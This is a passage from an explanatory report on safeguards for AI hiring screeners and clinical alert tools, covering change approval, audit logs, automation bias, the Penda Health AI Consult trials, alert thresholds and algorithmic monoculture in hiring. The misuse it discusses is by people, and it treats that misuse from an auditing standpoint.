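The three cases involve different people, so a control that stops one may not stop another. Most of the controls below are common in accounting and software security. The cases show where each control could have helped, but not that it would have worked.

Before anyone sets up the tool, the deployer should write down what staff may use it for and which tempting uses are forbidden.

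| Tool | Permitted use | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Example screener | Choosing 600 applications for recruiters to read for a named job | Rejecting applicants by age or ranking current staff for redundancy |
| Example clinic tool | Warning a clinician about a possible treatment error | Promoting a sponsor's drug |
| Forecast of a patient's recovery | Planning discharge and care at home | Setting the day when coverage ends or a target for staff |

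Whoever writes the list of permitted uses can undermine it with a vague phrase such as "supporting care decisions", which would allow almost anything. Managers can also get around the list without changing the software by rewarding staff who follow a forecast, so the list needs to cover targets and bonuses too.

The software should lock cut-offs, exclusion rules and the conditions that trigger an alert so that ordinary users can't change them. It should also leave out data that the permitted use doesn't require, such as an applicant's birth date. An administrator with the right password can undo the lock, and an employer can get around it by exporting the scores to a spreadsheet and removing older applicants there. An auditor should therefore compare the tool's shortlist with the people recruiters actually considered.

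**A second person should approve each proposed change.** The proposal should state the reason, the evidence, who asked for the change and whether anyone paid for it. Two people who report to the same sales manager provide little protection, because the manager can pressure both. An approver inside Practice Fusion would have had the same financial interest as the person who proposed the alert, which is a good reason to use an outside reviewer for sponsored content.

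Approval delays good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose an update would let the example clinic tool flag 70 treatment errors a day instead of 60, averting 49 instead of 42. During a five-day wait for approval, the clinic would miss the chance to avert 35 more errors, or about 0.2% of the 17,885 that the improved tool would avert in a year. In an emergency, one clinician should be able to switch off a dangerous rule immediately, and a second person should check the decision the next day. Without that check, someone could use the emergency route to turn off warnings about a sponsor's drug.

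Before a change goes live, the software should run the old and new versions on the same past cases and list every result that differs. Suppose someone adds an age limit to the example screener. In the last hiring round, 240 of the 2,400 applicants were over the limit, and 60 of them reached the shortlist. The new rule would remove all 60, and the second approver would see from the list that everyone removed was over the same age.

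The rerun would also show that the rule harms the employer. If 30 of the 60 people replaced were qualified and one in five of their replacements is, the shortlist loses 30 qualified people and gains 12. The benefit falls from 200 to 182, or 0.91 of its original value. A rerun can reveal a rule like this before it rejects anyone, though checking impact ratios is a separate task.

The person who picks the past cases could hide the problem by leaving out older applicants. A computer should therefore select the cases at random or use every case from the last round. A rule that takes effect only after a certain date could also go unnoticed, so the approver needs to read the rule as well as the results.

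The system should keep records that the operator cannot edit. For each recommendation, it should save the information it used, the software version, the settings and the result. It should also record every change to the settings and who made it. To reveal tampering, each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its code will no longer match the copy in the next one.

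An operator who controls the entire record could recalculate all the codes. To prevent this, the system should send the latest code to an outside organisation each day. The codes alone reveal nothing about patients or applicants. The operator can still keep decisions out of the record by making them by phone or in another program, and even a complete record is of little use if nobody reads it.

In the nH Predict dispute, such records could help to answer the central question of whether the forecast was used to decide when coverage ended. An investigator could look at patients whose own doctors wanted a longer stay and count how often coverage ended on the forecast date. Looking at all patients would be less informative, because an accurate forecast would often match the discharge date even if nobody relied on it.

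Sponsors should not choose the guidelines, triggers, treatment options or wording of medical advice. The staff who make these choices should not know which drugs bring in money, and their pay should not depend on sponsorship. Clinicians should be able to see who paid for any sponsored alert. Senior executives can defeat these safeguards because they manage both the clinical and sales teams. A sponsor can also get around them by funding the research or guideline that the clinical team relies on, so the outside reviewer should check where that evidence came from.

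The contract between provider and deployer should let the provider inspect the records and suspend a forbidden use. It should also let a clinic withdraw if the provider sells influence over the system's advice. A provider may hesitate to suspend a large customer, though, and the clause offers little protection when the provider and deployer belong to the same group, as with UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. A regulator or court would then have to step in.

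The suspension should cover only the misused function where possible. The example clinic tool prevents 42 treatment errors a day, so switching it off entirely for ten days would lead to 420 more errors. If its pain rules prevent five of those 42, switching off only those rules would lead to 50 more.

### When one drug's share of recommendations rises

A clinic can also look for signs of misuse after a change takes effect. Suppose the example clinic tool recommended a certain painkiller in 10% of pain visits before a change to its rules, and in 90 of the next 500 pain visits, or 18%, afterward.

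If the true rate were still 10%, the standard error, which measures how much the share would typically vary by chance, would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points

The 8-point rise is 8 / 1.34 = 6.0 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. This calculation treats the earlier 10% as exact. If that figure also came from only 500 visits, a two-proportion z-test would give about 3.6, which is still strong evidence of a real change. Repeat visits by the same patients would weaken the evidence somewhat, because those visits are not independent.

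The result calls for a review, but it doesn't prove corruption, because the change could have other causes. A new guideline may recommend the drug, a competing drug may be in short supply, or the clinic may have started to see patients with more severe pain.

The reviewers should first read the change record to see who proposed the new rule and whether a sponsor was involved. They can then run the old rule on the same 500 visits. Suppose it recommends the drug in 52 of them, compared with the 50 expected at the old rate of 10%. A change in patients then explains only about two of the 40 additional recommendations, and the new rule accounts for the other 38.

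Next, independent clinicians can review the visits where the two rules differ, without knowing which rule made which recommendation. If a new guideline supports nearly all 38 recommendations, the clinic can keep the new rule. If it supports only ten, the clinic should return to the old rule and investigate. At five minutes a visit, the review would take a little over three hours. The rest of the tool can keep working during the review.

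The clinic must also decide how large a rise should trigger a review. If it checks 200 drugs every week and reviews any rise above two standard errors, it can expect four or five false alarms a week. With a limit of four standard errors, it can expect about one every three years, though this estimate is less reliable for drugs the tool rarely recommends. For the painkiller, the higher limit would trigger a review at about 15.4%.

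If the clinic compared each period only with the one before, someone who knows the limit could avoid a review by raising the drug's share by one percentage point every 500 visits. The clinic should also compare the current share with a fixed starting point that the person who changes the rules cannot reset. A sponsor could also pay to keep a drug's share steady after a safety warning that should have reduced it. The monitor would show no change, so the clinic also needs to check its rules whenever the medical evidence changes.

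## Setting alerts and human review so that people catch errors

Many of the safeguards described so far end with a person checking the software's output. Most employers also keep a person in the process. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

A reviewer protects applicants and patients only if they have the time to look at the case, the information to judge it independently and a reason to disagree with the software. The recruiters in the example have no time to read the 1,800 applications the screener leaves out, so no one has really decided to reject those applicants. A recruiter who sees only the words "do not recommend" has too little information to find a mistake. Whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation also affects how the US Food and Drug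 Administration treats the software. Employees have little reason to disagree if their managers punish them for it, as plaintiffs allege UnitedHealth's managers did.

Even people who are free to disagree with a machine's advice often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow that advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes this bias to people having to divide their attention among several tasks. The paper adds that language models may worsen the bias because their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

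### People who followed biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited people online in the United States and asked them to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who picked only qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group.

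Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations that the researchers wrote to look like an AI system's. Some recommendations were balanced and some favoured one group. The "moderate" bias copied the preferences of three real language models. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 choices. The table shows the estimates for high-status jobs.

| Advice | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Participants who favoured white candidates |
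|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants reproduced it almost exactly. Doubting the advice did not fully protect them from its bias. When it was severely biased against white candidates, participants who called it poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour those candidates for high-status jobs. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

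However, the experiment gave participants little reason to disagree with the advice, because the four main candidates were equally good. A recruiter might resist advice to reject someone who is clearly better. The participants were also not professional recruiters with their own vacancies to fill. Even so, close decisions between similar candidates are common in hiring, and the results suggest that human review won't remove a screener's bias from those decisions.

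### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical studies can measure mistakes more directly, because the cases have correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

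*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that found much less harm from AI errors. Pathologists adopted a wrong answer from the AI model and became less accurate in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so its errors misled pathologists about 10% of the time. A hospital with a less accurate model could expect more harm even if its doctors were just as careful.

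The example clinic's benefit of 42 errors averted a day assumes that clinicians never replace a sound treatment with a worse one because of a false flag. If they did so at the same rate, for 10% of the 45 false flags, they would add 4.5 errors a day, reducing the net benefit to 37.5 errors averted a day.

Training doctors to use AI may not be enough for them to catch its errors. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a trial designed to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, which compared AI-trained doctors who received some wrong advice with others who received no wrong advice. In a talk on four studies of doctors and language models, summarised in KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians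 Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the speaker concluded that doctors remain vulnerable when the model errs.

Explanations do not reliably help people catch errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the effect.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

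An obvious remedy is to ask clinicians for their own answer before they see the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's opinion from the start. The other worked through each case with ordinary resources, recorded an answer, and then saw the model's opinion and a comparison of the two.

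Doctors who saw the AI opinion first scored 85% on a scale of diagnostic reasoning. Those who judged the case first scored 75% before seeing the AI opinion and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. On the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI opinion first did 8.9% better.

The model alone scored at least 87%, so doctors usually gained by following it. This result therefore doesn't show that judging first is useless against automation bias. To learn which order protects better against bad advice, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a model that is often wrong.

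Judging first also leaves a record of each doctor's initial answer. Among the doctors who judged first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the advice and fell in 12. A clinic that stores both answers can make the same count to see whether the tool helps its own staff. The clinic can limit the extra work to high-risk decisions or a random sample of visits.

The clinic should also withhold the clinician's first answer from the model until the model has given its own, because a second opinion that copies the first makes people more confident without giving them new information. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but they saw signs that the answer influenced it anyway.

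Other remedies have weak support or need more testing. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations, similar to those in workplace bias training, before choosing candidates. This seemed to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Decentrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which doctors learn how accurate the model usually is and see a coloured confidence signal for each case. The signal can help only if the model is more accurate on cases where the colour indicates higher confidence.

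### How AI Consult warns clinicians

The most thoroughly studied alert system of this kind is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built the tool and what went wrong while building it.

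In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team checked 100 of the responses and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct and useful advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs without a request. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription and moves on, the software sends the note so far to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours:

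- Green means that the model found no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- Red means a safety-critical concern. A message appears that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though he or she can still keep the original decision.

Penda first tried checking the note when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of an unfinished note, which produced more red alerts. The tool also raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so Penda relaxed the rule for those alerts.

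Too many alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because most of them don't matter. Penda checked whether clinicians were responding to alerts by counting the visits in which the last check of any part of the note was still red. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access to it, for comparison. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the alerts were changing very little.

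Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with others'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. This is good evidence that a warning needs support from managers and colleagues. Rewarding clinicians for lowering this share is risky, however, because they can do so by obeying every red alert, including the wrong ones.

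### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups of 20,589 and 18,990 add up to 39,579. The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Independent physicians rated the notes from these visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

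The main results cover the period from 1 March, when the coaching began.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

In February, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been chance.

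The raters defined errors broadly. Korom and colleagues report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the raters found such errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Treatment errors could include poor instructions to the patient as well as a wrong drug. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

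Raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. The colours sort visits by risk, but a clinician who treats green as approval will miss many errors.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work at OpenAI or Penda.

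### No clear change in patients' recovery in the 2026 trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the tool helps patients get better. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

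Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These raw rates are hard to compare because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, for example, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

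The trial did find better records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a thorough note and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

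The panel judged that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved good advice. In this trial, failing to fully follow good warnings was a bigger problem than following bad ones. A clinic that worries only about automation bias could make this problem worse by teaching its staff to distrust every alert.

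### How both results can hold

The 2025 study counted treatment errors, while the 2026 trial counted treatment failures. The 2025 study implies about 72 fewer errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients. The 2026 trial's results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so they can't distinguish a benefit of that size from no benefit.

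Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does.

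A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved clinicians' notes more than their care. The physicians who rated visits saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Their prescribing changed less. Among the patients with fever whose records the panel assessed in the 2026 trial, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

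Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested feedback from a language model at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after receiving the model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

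The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Human review therefore did little to separate good advice from bad. These health workers had less training than physicians and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients, so they may have lacked the knowledge to judge the advice. More experienced clinicians might do better.

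Coaching may also explain part of the difference. The larger error reductions in 2025 came while Penda was encouraging clinicians to use the tool, whereas the 2026 trial added no incentives. On the evidence so far, AI Consult improves records and written plans, seems safe, and may prevent a small number of treatment failures, though nobody has yet been able to measure that effect.

### Choosing the threshold for an alert

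Any alert system has to choose how likely an error must be before it interrupts someone. A lower threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

*Net benefit = true flags / n − (false flags / n) × t / (1 − t)*

Here *n* is the number of visits and *t* is the risk at which a flag is worth acting on. If a clinic is willing to check ten flagged visits to find one error, *t* is 10%. The fraction *t* / (1 − *t*) is then 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so nine false flags cancel out the value of one true flag.

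The example clinic tool has 60 true and 45 false flags in 1,000 visits:

60 / 1,000 − (45 / 1,000) × (1 / 9) = 0.060 − 0.005 = 0.055

This is worth as much as finding 55 errors per 1,000 visits with no false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold produces 70 true and 135 false flags:

70 / 1,000 − (135 / 1,000) × (1 / 9) = 0.070 − 0.015 = 0.055

The scores are equal because the lower threshold adds 10 true flags and 90 false ones, exactly the ratio the clinic said it would accept. With a different *t*, one of the thresholds would be better.

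| Risk at which a flag is worth acting on | Current threshold | Lower threshold | Flagging every visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.049 | 0.036 | −0.125 |

For a possible fatal drug reaction, clinicians might accept 19 false alarms to find one error, so *t* would be 5% and the lower threshold would be better. For an unnecessary cough medicine, *t* might be 20% or more. Clinicians should therefore set *t* separately for each kind of alert, before they see which threshold it favours.

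The formula leaves out alert fatigue, in which clinicians act on a smaller share of flags as the number of flags rises. At the current threshold, the example tool raises 105 flags a day, of which 60 (57%) are correct. Clinicians act on 70% of the correct flags, which averts 42 errors. At the lower threshold, the tool raises 205 flags a day, of which 70 (34%) are correct. If clinicians then act on only 40% of the correct flags, they avert 28 errors. The retained benefit is 28 / 42, or about 0.67, although the net benefit hasn't changed.

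Clinicians would have to act on at least 60% of correct flags for the lower threshold to match the current one. The fall to 40% is an assumption, so a clinic should measure its own response rate. It could try the lower threshold with a randomly chosen half of its clinicians for a few weeks and compare how many errors each half corrects.

A yellow bell like Penda's would let the clinic avoid the choice. Suppose the clinic keeps the original 105 flags as red alerts and shows the other 100 as yellow ones that don't interrupt. If clinicians respond to the red alerts as before and act on three of the ten correct yellow alerts, they avert 45 errors a day. The yellow alerts have to stay easy to ignore, or they will cause the same fatigue as the red ones.

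### When the tool should give no recommendation

Sometimes the safest output is no advice. The note may lack a fact the decision depends on, such as a child's weight. The patient may be unlike the patients the tool was tested on, or the tool may give different answers to the same case. In these situations, a confident recommendation misleads the clinician about how reliable the advice is.

Net benefit can show when the tool should withhold flags. Suppose 60 of the example clinic's 1,000 daily visits have incomplete notes, and the tool raises 2 of its 60 true flags and 27 of its 45 false flags on those visits. With *t* at 10%, these flags are worth 2 − 27 / 9 = −1, so they do more harm than good. Withholding them raises the tool's net benefit from 0.055 to 0.056. Clinicians then avert 40.6 errors a day instead of 42, a retained benefit of 0.97, and have 29 fewer alerts to read.

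If the two errors could be fatal, however, the tool should keep these flags. With *t* at 2%, they are worth 2 − 27 × (0.02 / 0.98) = 1.4. A rule for withholding advice should therefore exempt the most dangerous errors.

When the tool withholds advice, the screen should show a separate mark, such as a grey one, with the reason ("Not checked: no weight recorded"), so that the clinician doesn't mistake missing advice for a clean result. The clinician can then add the weight and get advice. The clinic should also count these marks by patient group, because a tool that often withholds advice for young children gives them less protection.

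A hiring screener needs a similar option, because many systems would otherwise give an unreadable résumé a low score. Suppose the example screener can't read 30 of the 2,400 applications and leaves them all off the shortlist. One in six applicants is qualified, so if recruiters read these 30 applications instead of the 30 lowest-scoring ones on the shortlist, they gain about five qualified applicants. They lose 7.5 if a quarter of those they drop are qualified. The benefit falls from 200 to 197.5, a retained benefit of 0.99, and no applicant is rejected because of an unusual file format.

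Reviewers can also wait to look at the tool's advice. A recruiter who reads an application before opening its score has to form an opinion without it. An employer could hide the scores for a random tenth of the shortlist and compare recruiters' decisions with and without them.

### Testing reviewers with known cases

The random sample of rejected applications shows how often the screener is wrong. To find out whether people notice its errors, an employer needs cases with known answers.

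The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues included an unqualified fifth candidate as an attention check. The AI never recommended this person, whose résumé described a different occupation. Participants still selected the candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), and the researchers excluded those trials because the participants had evidently not paid attention. An employer can't discard the results when its recruiters make the same mistake, but it can learn from the mistake that they are reading too fast.

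A useful set of test cases has four kinds:

| Case | Tool's advice | What a good reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicant | Recommend | Agrees |
| Qualified applicant | Do not recommend | Overrules the tool |
| Unqualified applicant | Recommend | Overrules the tool |
| Unqualified applicant | Do not recommend | Agrees |

The test should include cases where the tool is right, because otherwise a reviewer who overruled everything would get a perfect score. Two experienced recruiters should agree on the correct answer for each case before anyone uses it. The test applications should look like real ones, and the software should remove them before anyone sends out interview invitations.

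To measure automation bias, the employer can give two groups of reviewers the same cases, one group with wrong advice from the tool and the other with none. Suppose the group without advice judges 80 of 100 cases correctly and the group with wrong advice judges 55 correctly. The wrong advice would have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 12 to 38. If both groups had scored 55, the problem would be the reviewers' knowledge or workload, and hiding the tool's advice would not help.

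These tests take up some reading time. If 12 of the 600 applications recruiters read in each round are test cases, they displace 12 real ones from the bottom of the shortlist, about three of them from qualified people. The benefit falls from 200 to 197, so the retained benefit is 0.985. After ten rounds, the employer has 120 test results, enough to assess the team but not each recruiter.

A clinic can test clinicians in a practice session that uses old notes, with some correct alerts and some wrong ones. It should not put false alerts into real patients' records, because a clinician might act on one. Clinicians will probably be more careful when they know it is practice, so their results will look better than their everyday work. The clinic can check for this difference by reviewing a few real alerts each week and judging whether the clinician was right to follow or dismiss each one, as the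 Kenyan panel did.

Staff should know that the tests exist and what happens to the results. If one recruiter misses far more cases than the others, coaching may help. If nearly everyone misses the same kind of case, the employer should change the screen, the threshold or the number of applications each person has to read.

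## Reducing shared errors when many organisations use one provider

Careful reviewers can correct a screener's mistakes at their own company, but a rejected applicant who applies elsewhere may be assessed by the same screener again. Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. If the employers' decisions are independent, 6.4% of applicants (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) are rejected by all three. That figure rises to 40% if the employers share one model with the same inputs and cut-off.

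| Outcome for an applicant to all three | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| All three reject | 6.4% | 40% |
| Some reject and some accept | 72% | 0% |
| All three accept | 21.6% | 60% |

Either way, an average of 1.8 employers accept each applicant, so an employer that looks only at its own figures sees no difference. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms. It can lead to systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to rejects them.

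### Applicants whom every model rejected

Researchers can measure systemic rejection in the pymetrics records because about 534,000 people in them applied to more than one position. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of the people who made four applications received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who made ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 21 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. The 10% figure is much more precise because 35,712 people made four applications.

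The researchers compared these rates with a baseline that assumes each position's decisions are independent. If four positions have rejection rates of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, an applicant to all four would then be rejected from every one in 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.6% of cases. The baseline averages this calculation over the positions that people actually applied to. As a rough guide, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would give about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The observed rates were above the baseline for every number of applications.

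Identical models explain little of the excess. Different employers shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to two employers with the same one. The more likely cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's stored game results. Two models that weight the same results similarly will usually produce the same decision.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani's team treated résumés with the same name and other key details as one applicant. Of the applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, against a baseline of 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent with companies deciding independently.

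This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his colleagues counted calls from employers, which followed about a quarter of applications, while pymetrics recommended more than half of its applicants. They also covered only entry-level jobs. Most importantly, they designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even perfect screeners would all reject someone who lacks a skill that every employer needs. Without a separate measure of ability, nobody can tell how much of the excess in the pymetrics data is due to mistakes.

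In a simulation, the company ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, which gives some idea of whether rejected people had simply applied for the wrong jobs. Even the least successful applicant passed 52 models. But a person with that record who applies to ten jobs that use randomly chosen models from this set still has about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten.

People don't apply at random, so the researchers also limited each applicant to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications, an average of 145 models. Under this limit, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent. Passing a model only puts an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

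### Why a better shared ranking can lead to worse hires

Shared rankings can also harm employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two employers can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still make worse hires than if both had kept their own recruiters.

A small case shows how. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either of two employers. Each employer hires one person, in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate who is left. An employer can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's ranking that is identical for everyone who uses it. One of the paper's models gives each possible ranking this probability:

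*P = φ⁻ᵈ / Z*

Here *d* is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, *φ* measures accuracy, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If *φ* is 2 for each recruiter and 2.15 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59%. The table shows the average value of an employer's hire.

| This employer uses | Other employer uses its recruiter | Other employer uses the algorithm |
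|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| The algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each employer gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 61.7 each, instead of the 62.1 they would get if both used recruiters. They do worse because they give up the fresh look that a second recruiter would take at the candidates. Two recruiters both overlook the best candidate 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for two employers using the shared ranking.

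The loss here is under 1%, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better. With *φ* at 3, each employer would get 65.4 even if both used it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also modest. In one, sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%, and in another, with three employers, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The result also depends on how rankings go wrong, and in one standard model sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which sets limits on the loss in this type of market, concludes that monoculture is "not that bad".

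### Whether one provider leaves more people without work

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics confuse being rejected by a screener with failing to get a job. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain without work whether or not the employers share a ranking. An employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on the list, so the runner-up at one company may get the job at another.

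The argument holds for the total number of jobs, and it corrects an easy misreading of the 40% in the opening example. It is weaker on which applicants miss out and for how long. In Hedden and Raghavan's model, employers work down a full ranking until they fill their vacancies. But pymetrics recommends more than half of the applicants for a typical position, far more than most employers will hire, so employers rarely have reason to consider anyone below the cut-off.

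Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the same people would be rejected year after year, because a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. They describe a system that forwards old scores from one employer to the next as a very strict form of monoculture. But reusing game results for 330 days comes close to it, and a qualification gained during that time would not change those results.

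The two authors concede that separate algorithms have an advantage when each is as accurate as the shared one. In their simulations, employers with separate algorithms hired better people than employers sharing one, and learned more over time about which candidates were good. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates was best at choosing whom to hire.

That last result depends on the errors being independent. In one of the simulations, each estimate has a typical error of 0.5. Averaging four such estimates reduces the typical error to 0.25 if their errors are independent, but only to about 0.42 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that independence is unrealistic and that pooling every employer's information may not be practical.

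A shared ranking can also leave vacancies unfilled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies employers that can interview only a limited number of people. For example, two employers might have one interview each and a choice of two candidates, whose chances of passing are 90% and 80%. If both interview the stronger candidate, they can make only one hire. If one of them interviews the other candidate, they make 1.7 hires on average. The employer that switches also gains, because its chance of making a hire rises from 45% (half of 90%) to 80%.

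When there are many employers and few interviews, avoiding the same candidates can multiply total hires by nearly the number of employers, so ten employers could together hire almost ten times as many people. However, each employer needs to know how many others are interviewing a candidate. Baek and colleagues show that an employer would need hundreds of past cases to work this out from its own records. The provider could display the number without naming the other employers. This safeguard does not reduce the screener's accuracy, but the evidence for it is mathematical, and the study did not include a test on real recruiters.

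One dominant provider probably has little effect on how many people have jobs, unless employers pursue the same candidates. The better-supported concern is that the same applicants will be rejected repeatedly, some of them because of a mistake that no other employer will notice.

### How alike language models err

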